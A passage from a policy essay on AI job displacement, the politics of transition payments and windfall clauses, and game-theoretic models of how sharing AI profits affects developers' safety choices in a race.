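Moderate cuts had no effect on unrest, and tax rises had little, which suggests that taxes could pay for a transition fund without causing much unrest. The figures are less alarming than they sound, because a peaceful demonstration of 100 people counts as an incident. The increase came mainly from demonstrations, riots and strikes, and hardly at all from assassinations or attempted coups.

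A recession could cause both spending cuts and protests, so Ponticelli and Voth looked at cuts that could be predicted from neighbouring countries' earlier decisions, since governments tend to copy their neighbours. They estimated that a cut of 2.5% of GDP led to 1.7 extra incidents per 10 million people. The simple comparison gives 0.16. Both methods link cuts to unrest, but the estimates differ tenfold, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

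In the simple comparison, deep spending cuts were associated with more unrest than deep recessions. When the economy shrank by 2% and the government cut spending by 1% of GDP, the model predicted 0.11 incidents per 10 million people. Increasing the cut to 10% of GDP raised the prediction to 0.72, while keeping the cut at 1% and increasing the fall in output to 10% raised it only to 0.27. People may protest more when a government takes something away than when they lose income in the market.

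Unemployment can also make people give up on politics. In *Marienthal* (1933), Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. Most families became resigned rather than rebellious. Borrowing from the library roughly halved, even though people had far more time to read. This was one village in the 1930s, but it shows that mass unemployment does not always lead to revolt.

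### What people expect

In April 2026, the Policy Institute at King's College London asked people in Britain which statement came closest to their view (*AI and the Future of Work*, 2026).

| | Public | University students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22% | 34% | 10% |
| AI will eliminate jobs, but not fast enough to cause unrest | 31% | 33% | 44% |
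| New jobs will appear fast enough for society to adapt | 16% | 24% | 35% |
| Don't know | 31% | 10% | 10% |

About four in ten of those who expected AI to eliminate jobs also expected unrest, though that doesn't mean they planned to join it. Most people still seemed to think the threat was to other people's jobs. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that 57% of the public thought AI would lead to widespread unemployment, but 55% of workers weren't worried about losing their own job to it. Opinion could change quickly if more workers came to feel personally at risk.

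In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of American respondents were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

Sharing the money might not satisfy these people if the government offers it instead of regulation. In the British survey, 53% supported taxing companies that replace workers with AI to fund retraining, and 53% supported retraining guaranteed by the government. More people, 66%, wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development.

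### Would backlash make decisions about AI worse?

This claim has the least evidence behind it, and it may be wrong. Someone who thinks developers are moving too fast might welcome angry voters, because after a year of mass layoffs those voters might finally get a safety law passed that companies had blocked for years. If the public had stayed calm, the companies might have kept blocking it.

The history of trade gives some reason to worry, because anger about jobs often changed policy on other issues. Many European voters who had lost out to robots supported parties that campaigned mainly against immigration. Autor and colleagues cite research by James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, who found that members of the US Congress from areas hit by imports voted for more protectionist trade bills, regardless of party. The press release on Margalit's study describes one such bill, which would have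 made companies tell customers when a call was going abroad and pay a fee for each such call.

A similar law might charge a fee for each call an AI system answers. It would save some call-centre jobs but do nothing about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A backlash could also weaken the moderate politicians who usually negotiate laws between parties, and bring in governments that distrust international agreements. Those governments might be tough on AI companies at home while refusing to sign a treaty on dangerous AI. Backlash therefore seems more likely to make AI policy erratic than consistently too strict or too lax.

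### Do payments calm people down?

Margalit also provides the best-known evidence that help for displaced workers can reduce political backlash. The study compared 22,287 applications for trade assistance, covering 2.1 million workers, with votes in 3,111 counties. President George W. Bush lost about one vote in 2004 for every 7.1 jobs lost to foreign competition, or 180,000 votes in total. He lost fewer where the government had approved more of the harmed workers for training and income support.

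The job losses had a small effect to begin with. Margalit, as quoted by the political science site Good Authority, puts it at about 0.2 percentage points of the national vote, the same as the effect of a half-point rise in unemployment. Places where more workers got approval may also have differed in other ways, such as having stronger unions, which could both fill in the applications and influence how people voted.

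Later research on the same programme is less encouraging. In *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, Kim and Gulotty (2024) argue that compensation can lose a government votes because it also makes voters aware of the harm that trade has done. They studied the years 1990 to 2007, using an administrative quirk that affected who got access to the help. A claims handler who received a letter offering "AI adjustment assistance" would likewise learn that AI had displaced her, and her neighbours probably would too.

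Slow help can itself cause problems. Balcazar and Lee (2025) studied the effects of delays by using the government's nearly random assignment of applications for help to officials, some of whom were slower than others. Delays changed how people in the affected communities voted and what they thought. This is worrying for a fund that would have to investigate whether AI caused each job loss.

*The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* reports the result that best fits the stability argument. Counties with a history of successful applications for trade assistance made fewer demands for protection against imports, even after allowing for how hard imports had hit them. If AI works the same way, people who get help may be less likely to demand a ban on the technology. But this again compares places that were good at getting help with places that weren't.

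The evidence is stronger for what happens when a government takes support away. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), the economist Thiemo Fetzer studied the British welfare cuts that began in 2010. Areas that lost more money swung further towards the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union. Fetzer also followed individuals over time and found a similar shift among those who lost benefits, such as tenants whose housing benefit fell because they had a spare bedroom. This makes it harder to attribute the result to other local changes.

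Fetzer concludes that Britain might have voted to stay in the EU without the austerity cuts. Leave won with 51.9% of the vote, so a shift of two percentage points to Remain would have reversed the result. This conclusion is less secure than the link between the cuts and support for UKIP, because it depends on how many of UKIP's new supporters would otherwise have voted to stay.

Research by Fetzer and by Ponticelli and Voth shows that withdrawing support can provoke people, but the evidence that new support calms them is much weaker. A transition fund that pays generously for five years and then expires could therefore leave a country less stable than a smaller fund that lasts. The same applies to a dividend that drops whenever AI share prices do. In France in 1995 and Italy in 1994, two cases that Ponticelli and Voth examine closely, protests began around the time the government announced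 cuts, before most of the cuts took effect. A government that expects to reduce payments later should say so at the beginning.

### When nobody needs the people who receive the money

The stability argument assumes that whoever makes the payments will keep making them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives a serious reason to doubt this. It argues that companies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over most of those roles, companies and governments can prosper while giving less and less weight to what people want.

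This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. Employers save money when they automate jobs, and government departments that automate decisions get them faster and cheaper. These changes reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers have less reason to oppose laws that harm workers, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has good reason to pass the laws they want. Kulveit and colleagues also include culture, since AI systems could come to produce most of the news, entertainment and arguments that shape what people ask for.

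If an insurer's 200 claims handlers go on strike, customers don't get paid and the insurer has to negotiate. Once AI has replaced those workers and they live on benefits, they can't put that pressure on the insurer, because claims get paid without them.

The government's finances change too. If AI replaces a claims handler and the insurer keeps the saving, corporate tax makes up for most of the lost tax on her wages, whether or not she works again. If the government also pays her $30,000 a year, she becomes an expense instead of a source of revenue. A government that cared only about its budget would then have a reason to cut her payment, whereas before it would have had a reason to keep her healthy and trained.

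Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the same idea in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They compare AI with oil in countries that suffer from the "resource curse". A ruler who can live off oil doesn't need a productive population to tax, so he has less reason to build good schools or share power. Drago and Laine expect the people who control AI to have the same incentives in every country where AI does most of the work.

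Several oil-rich Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but very little say in government. Even if the benefits continue and those citizens live comfortably for decades, they depend on rulers they can't remove. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, avoided this. This is a reason to settle who controls the money from AI before there is much of it.

People displaced by AI could lose the bargaining power that French and Italian workers used to defend their pensions. In 1995, the French prime minister, Alain Juppé, announced a plan to cut pensions and other spending. Civil servants and public-utility workers went on strike, and Juppé dropped the pension changes. In Italy a year earlier, trade unions had led the resistance to pension cuts. These workers could defend their benefits because their countries needed their work. Ponticelli and Voth also found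 that spending cuts led to unrest only in democracies. They suggest that less democratic governments may repress protests, in which case recipients there would have little protection.

People's power to cause trouble is a danger if they use it to demand bad policies, but it is also part of the reason governments treat them well, which complicates the stability argument. Some historians and economists think Western elites extended the vote partly to reduce the threat of revolution. If payments made people content and AI made their work unnecessary, a government might have much less to fear from cutting the payments later.

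Workers' loss of bargaining power becomes severe only when AI can do nearly everything. RAND estimates that AI could displace 10% to 15% of working hours over 15 years, which would leave most workers as necessary as they are now. The loss of bargaining power is therefore a poor reason to refuse help to people who lose their jobs this decade, but it does justify making that help hard to cancel while workers still have the power to insist on it.

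### What could keep the payments going

People who own shares in AI companies don't need anyone to approve their income each year. To stop that income, a government would have to seize their shares or tax them heavily, which is harder than reducing a benefit. However, shareholders still depend on courts and police to protect their property. A company can also stop paying dividends, and small shareholders may be unable to make it resume.

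A legal right to payments would let people sue if the money stopped. The right is strongest in a contract, such as a windfall clause, because neither side can change the terms alone. A benefit that exists only in ordinary law is much weaker. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled against Ephram Nestor, who had paid Social Security taxes for years and lost his pension when the government deported him. The court held that paying in doesn't give workers a property right to their benefits, so Congress can change them. A constitutional right would be more secure, but very hard to obtain in America.

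The vote is the most reassuring protection because people keep it when they lose their jobs. Retired people are the best example. Employers don't need them and they cost the government a great deal, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This is strong evidence that people can have political power without being economically useful.

But retired people have allies among workers, most of whom expect to retire and many of whom have retired parents, so they want pensions to continue too. No known democracy has had most adults of every age depending on payments in an economy that doesn't need their work. Elections also matter only if officials, police and soldiers accept the result. At present, a leader who tries to stay in office after losing needs many people to obey, and some of them will refuse. AI systems that did those jobs might obey whoever controlled them.

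Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful than rely on payments. They want developers to build AI that ordinary people control and that makes them better at their work. They also want stronger democratic institutions. This approach would preserve people's bargaining power for as long as it worked. But an employer who can get the same result more cheaply without a worker will usually do so, so the approach may only delay the loss of that power. Kulveit and colleagues see a role for taxing AI revenue and sharing it, but not as a complete solution.

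The protections fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. If a future legislature cut a benefit, people would still have their shares. If companies withheld dividends, voters could tax the profits. But these protections depend on people keeping real control over the government, which no payment can guarantee.

### Work gives people more than money

Even a secure payment might leave people angry or miserable if they miss having a job. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested this with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Some got weekly work, some got about the same amount of money without working, and others got neither. The work improved people's mental wellbeing substantially more than the money did. When offered the chance to keep working for a while without pay, 66% of those with jobs accepted.

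People in a refugee camp have little else to do, so the effect could be smaller for people with more ways to fill their time. Research on German workers offers another reason for hope. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. Their days hardly changed, but nobody expected them to work any more. Part of the harm from unemployment may therefore come from failing to do what everyone else does, and that part might shrink if far fewer people had jobs.

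During the transition, most people would still be working, so a 45-year-old claims supervisor living on payments would see her friends go to work every morning. Anelli and colleagues' study of robots also suggests that the political effects aren't only about income, since people more exposed to robots were less likely to have a permanent contract and also saw themselves as worse off. A fund meant to promote stability would probably have to spend some money on jobs, or on organised activities that other people respect, even if sending cheques were cheaper.

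### Buying consent

Payments might also shield signatories from regulation that is necessary, which would be a serious drawback for the public. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signing could protect against "adverse regulation", and they add that people who expect to benefit might press governments not to interfere.

Suppose outside testers find that a new model could help terrorists, and a regulator wants to delay its release for a year. The company announces that the delay will cost every adult in the country a $1,000 dividend. Some people will still support the delay, but the regulator now has to persuade people who were counting on the money. The payments would have reduced the pressure for drastic action when it was justified.

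A windfall clause could give a company this protection long before the company paid anything. O'Keefe and colleagues know that critics accuse AI companies of "ethics washing", or making ethical promises that change little. They reply that signing would be a "convincing, costly signal" of good intentions. But their legal case depends on the clause being cheap, so the cost of signing can't prove much. Signing would be convincing only from a company close to a windfall, and such a company has the least reason to sign.

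The evidence on trade assistance doesn't settle whether payments make societies more stable or only win workers' consent. The weaker backlash that Margalit found could mean that the help solved some of the workers' problems, or that it made them less inclined to oppose a policy that was still hurting them. Kim and Gulotty's results suggest that compensation can also remind people of the harm, so a company that pays in the hope of gaining goodwill might not get it.

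Some designs make it harder for companies to buy consent. If a government collects the money through general taxes on profits and pays a fixed benefit from its own budget, no single company can take credit for the payment or threaten to withdraw it. If the money has to come directly from the companies, an independent distributor could keep a reserve large enough to maintain payments for several years. The regulator could then delay a model's release without affecting anyone's next payment.

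## Does sharing the prize make AI developers more careful?

A company that expects the first developer of very capable AI to take nearly everything has a strong reason to skip a month of safety tests. If the winner had to share, a company would lose less by coming second, and the month of tests would be easier to justify. Sharing could have this effect before any money is paid, because the effect depends on what companies expect. Researchers have worked out what a windfall clause might do to a race between developers.

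### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing. A winner that chose 0.25 would have a 75% chance of causing one.

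Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a rival's success to the losers depends on their enmity, e, which measures how much they mind it. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At e = 0.8, a rival's success is worth 0.2.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is then its chance of success. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

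s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses its lead divided by the enmity, Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, it chooses 0.25. If it chose 0.3, the second team would gain by undercutting it.

### What the clause changes

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by the winner to give away a share τ of the prize. They also add donation enmity, e_wc, which measures how companies feel about the causes that receive the money. At 0, a donation is as good as keeping the profits, and at 1, it is as bad as a disaster. The winner's safety becomes

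safety = Δ/(λe), up to a maximum of 1, where λ = (1 − τ)/(1 − τe_wc)

If the winner gives away half the prize and donation enmity is 0.2, λ is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. That reduces the effective enmity from 0.8 to 0.44 and raises safety from 0.25 to 0.45. Both companies' expected payoffs rise, the leader's from 0.25 to 0.41 and the rival's from 0.05 to 0.23. The leader gains even though it has promised away half the prize, because it is much more likely to have a prize to share.

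The next table applies the formula to other pledges, with the same lead and enmity.

| Share given away | Donation enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.25 | 75% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 79% | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |

Under the illustrative brackets that O'Keefe and colleagues suggested in 2020, a company with profits of 2% of gross world product would give away about 10% of them, which would barely change how careful developers are. A company racing for a prize of $100 billion a year would owe nothing, so the clause wouldn't affect that race. A clause meant to make developers more careful would have to take much more than these brackets do.

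The bottom row shows that even a large pledge does not improve safety if companies don't value the donations. Giving away half the prize makes winning less attractive, but it makes avoiding a disaster less attractive in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. In this model, safety improves only because the losers get something they care about. A company that cares only about its own profits gains nothing from a fund that fights malaria, whoever pays into it.

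### If managers choose the causes

In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, the forum writer Larks (2023) argues that the winning company's managers would probably control the donations. A founder who owns 10% of a company would normally receive 10% of its profits. If the clause takes half the profits, the founder receives 5% and decides where another 50% goes. The founder couldn't spend that 50% on personal luxuries but might give it to political causes. Technology executives often disagree about politics, so some would race harder to stop a rival from controlling the money. Larks adds that many rivals own shares in the winner through pensions and index funds, so the clause would also reduce what they receive if they lose the race.

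Bova and colleagues assume that winners and losers feel the same about the donations. Their model can be extended to Larks's case, though neither source does this calculation. Suppose the winner gives away half the prize and values the donations as much as its own money, while rivals regard them with an enmity of 0.9. Then

effective enmity = (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.85

and safety falls from 0.25 to 0.2/0.85, or about 0.24. The harm is small because the rivals already minded losing almost as much as they could. The bigger loss is that the clause no longer raises safety to 0.45.

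A reader replied to Larks that the designs in the 2020 report would pay a trust outside the developer's control. Larks answered that no company seemed to have set up such a trust in binding form, and that managers would have a lot of say in its design. Larks doubted that company boards would help much, since many technology founders hold shares with extra votes or have boards full of friends.

An independent distributor solves the problem, provided it is independent as soon as the company signs. Larks's own suggestion, naming the beneficiaries in advance, also works, especially if every company names the same ones. Rivals then know that a fixed part of the prize will go to the same place whoever wins. But O'Keefe and colleagues suggest winning companies' support by letting them influence how the money is spent, which would bring back some of the problem.

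### Would companies gain by joining?

Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by signing a windfall clause before anyone knows who will lead, even if they promise the entire windfall. In their main example, two companies have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities that could fall between 0 and 2. Both gain as long as donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. Their formulas give the following results for more than two companies.

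| Companies | Chance of disaster without a clause | Highest donation enmity at which they gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.67 |

More competitors make the race more dangerous, so companies gain more from ending the danger. With three or more competitors, companies would sign a windfall clause even if they valued the donations slightly less than a rival's victory.

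Developers often have even more reason to sign once they know who is ahead. The leader then prefers the smallest pledge that makes the race completely safe. With a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.8 and donation enmity of 0.2, that pledge is 79% of the prize. It raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.84. Bova and colleagues conclude that a company that signed early would seldom want to leave later, though the leader might want to negotiate a smaller pledge. This conclusion doesn't cover whether a court could hold the company to its pledge.

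This is much more optimistic than the usual view that a company has more to lose by signing as it gets closer to a windfall, because the model counts the disasters the clause prevents. But the model also assumes all the companies agree on how dangerous the race is, and in practice they don't. A board that puts the chance of disaster at 1% would see a 79% pledge as almost pure cost.

### When a competitor refuses

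Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if all competitors sign, so that no company is the only one bound. Economists call this an assurance contract. It makes signing safer, but a single refusal would stop the whole scheme, and companies founded later would have to sign too.

In the model, the leader's signature seems to matter more than the rival's. Safety rises to 0.40 if only the leader promises half the prize, since the rival still gets something it values when the leader wins, but to just 0.26 if the rival alone promises. These figures come from applying the same payoffs to one signatory at a time, which Bova and colleagues don't do.

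They also assume that signing leaves the leader's capability unchanged. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that signing will reduce it, because investors can expect higher returns from a company that hasn't signed. If the leader lost investment and its lead shrank from 0.2 to 0.1, safety would fall to 0.20, which is lower than with no clause. If the other company took the lead, the eventual winner might not have promised to share the prize.

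Investors' reaction would depend on the size of the pledge. Suppose they think the signatory has a 20% chance of a $2.4 trillion windfall. The illustrative brackets would take about 10.5% of it, so the signatory would still look better than an otherwise identical rival with a 17% chance. If the clause took 79%, even a rival with a 5% chance would look better than the signatory. A clause strong enough to reduce the pressure to race is therefore likely to drive investors away unless every serious competitor signs.

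Giving new investors first claim on windfall profits would help a signatory raise money. But it would also reduce what developers can expect to gain from the donations if they lose, and that expectation makes them less eager to cut corners. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid creating bad incentives.

### Several winners, and competing states

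Bova and colleagues model a race with one winner and leave races with several winners for later work. If four companies all end up with profitable AI, coming second is less of a disaster even without a windfall clause, so a clause has less enmity to reduce. Each company might also earn too little to owe much under it. The clause therefore matters most when one company could take almost all the profits.

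Races between states are harder to calm this way. The model assumes the winner can divide the prize, as it can with profits, but a government that wants AI for military superiority can't donate a share of that superiority. O'Keefe and colleagues define "firm" broadly enough to include nations, but their legal and financial analysis focuses on companies.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two sides, such as the United States and China, deciding when to deploy AGI. If the system turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same loss whichever deployed it. Tan argues that this loss does not affect the decision to go first, because a side that waits gives up the prize and is still exposed to the disaster.

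Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each side $10 trillion. If the winner takes everything, each side will rush to deploy once the prize is worth $1.25 trillion. But the side that deploys should expect to lose money unless the prize is worth at least $3.75 trillion, and the two sides together should expect to lose unless it is worth $6.25 trillion. Tan calls the range in which a side deploys at an expected loss to itself the "suicide region". Sharing the prize with the loser can remove it. With p for the chance that the system is safe, D for each side's loss in a disaster and I for the cost of deployment, the share needed is

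(1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D) = $2 trillion / $5 trillion = 40%

The worse the disaster, the closer this share gets to half.

Tan cites the windfall clause as a way to share the prize, but in Tan's model the money goes to the rival. The 2020 clause would pay a distributor that serves the whole world. If a company made $2.4 trillion in profits and the distributor divided the $251 billion payment equally among all people, China's 1.4 billion people would receive about $43 billion, or 1.8% of the profits, far below 40%. A treaty that promised each country a large fixed share would fit the model much better than a company's promise to humanity.

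### Harm to people outside the race

In the race models, developers lose everything they were competing for if a disaster happens, but they would keep at least some of it after many real disasters. If a terrorist used an AI system to make a biological weapon, thousands of people might die while the developer stayed in business. That possibility gives the developer less reason to be careful than it has in the models, even if it has no competitors. Sharing the prize doesn't correct this, because the company still doesn't bear the victims' losses.

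Tan's second proposal, private liability, addresses it more directly. A developer would have to deposit money before deploying a system and would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the $10 trillion example, the deposit would have to be $20 trillion to make the developer as cautious as the two competitors would jointly choose to be. Combining Tan's formulas shows that if the winner also gave the loser 20% of the prize, a $10 trillion deposit would be enough. Nobody could deposit either sum, as Tan admits, but smaller deposits would still discourage reckless deployment. The $20 trillion deposit is based only on the two competitors' losses, so one that also covered everyone else's would have to be larger.

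### How much difference could sharing make?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies. In the model, the companies spend half their computing power on research and take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe along the way from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range. The winner gets half of the industry's eventual value, and all three companies share the other half regardless of who wins.

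| Change to the race | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Prize is a quarter of the industry's value | 8% | 49% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins | 0.33% | 12% |
| One limit on research for all three companies | 0.06% | 6% |

The winner would have to give away two-thirds of the prize to reduce it from half to a quarter of the industry's value. In this model, that would make companies more careful even if they cared nothing about the donations, because each also has a business of its own that a catastrophe would destroy, and that business matters more when the prize is smaller. This is a better reason to expect sharing to work on ordinary companies than the one Bova and colleagues give.

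Limiting research at all companies would do far more, stretching the 18 months to 69 and giving safety research time to catch up. If only one company slowed down that much, the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%. All these figures depend on Gan's assumptions. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, competition for the prize accounts for less of the danger, so sharing it would probably help less.

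### Watching each other

Companies may slow down even without a windfall clause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. If either gets too far ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. The companies race when this risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and a leader pauses to let safety or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

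Tan finds that the size of the disaster makes no difference to the race, while Fudenberg and Koh find that a greater risk can stop it. In Tan's model, the rival deploys even if one side waits, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, the rival can see the pause and pause too. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems to describe companies that compete month after month better, at least until one of them is about to finish.

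It also depends on each company knowing what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that pausing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result. When the risk is high relative to profits, the companies in its model want to stop only if their rivals stop too. If they can't monitor each other well, each may hold out in the hope that the other stops first.

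Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67% if everyone knows every team's. The teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to what they learn later. *Racing to Ruin* points out that such a model can't show how companies might coordinate over time. If developers can keep adjusting their safety levels, a windfall clause would probably work better alongside rules that make them disclose what they have built.

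*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of players choose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more each round. The player who got further won a prize of 100 units of experimental money, or the two split it if they tied. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. However, only players who won or tied risked a setback, so the game didn't test how players behave when a disaster would harm them both. A future experiment could add a shared disaster, promise the loser 10%, 30% or 50% of the prize, and test whether players who fell behind still took the risk.
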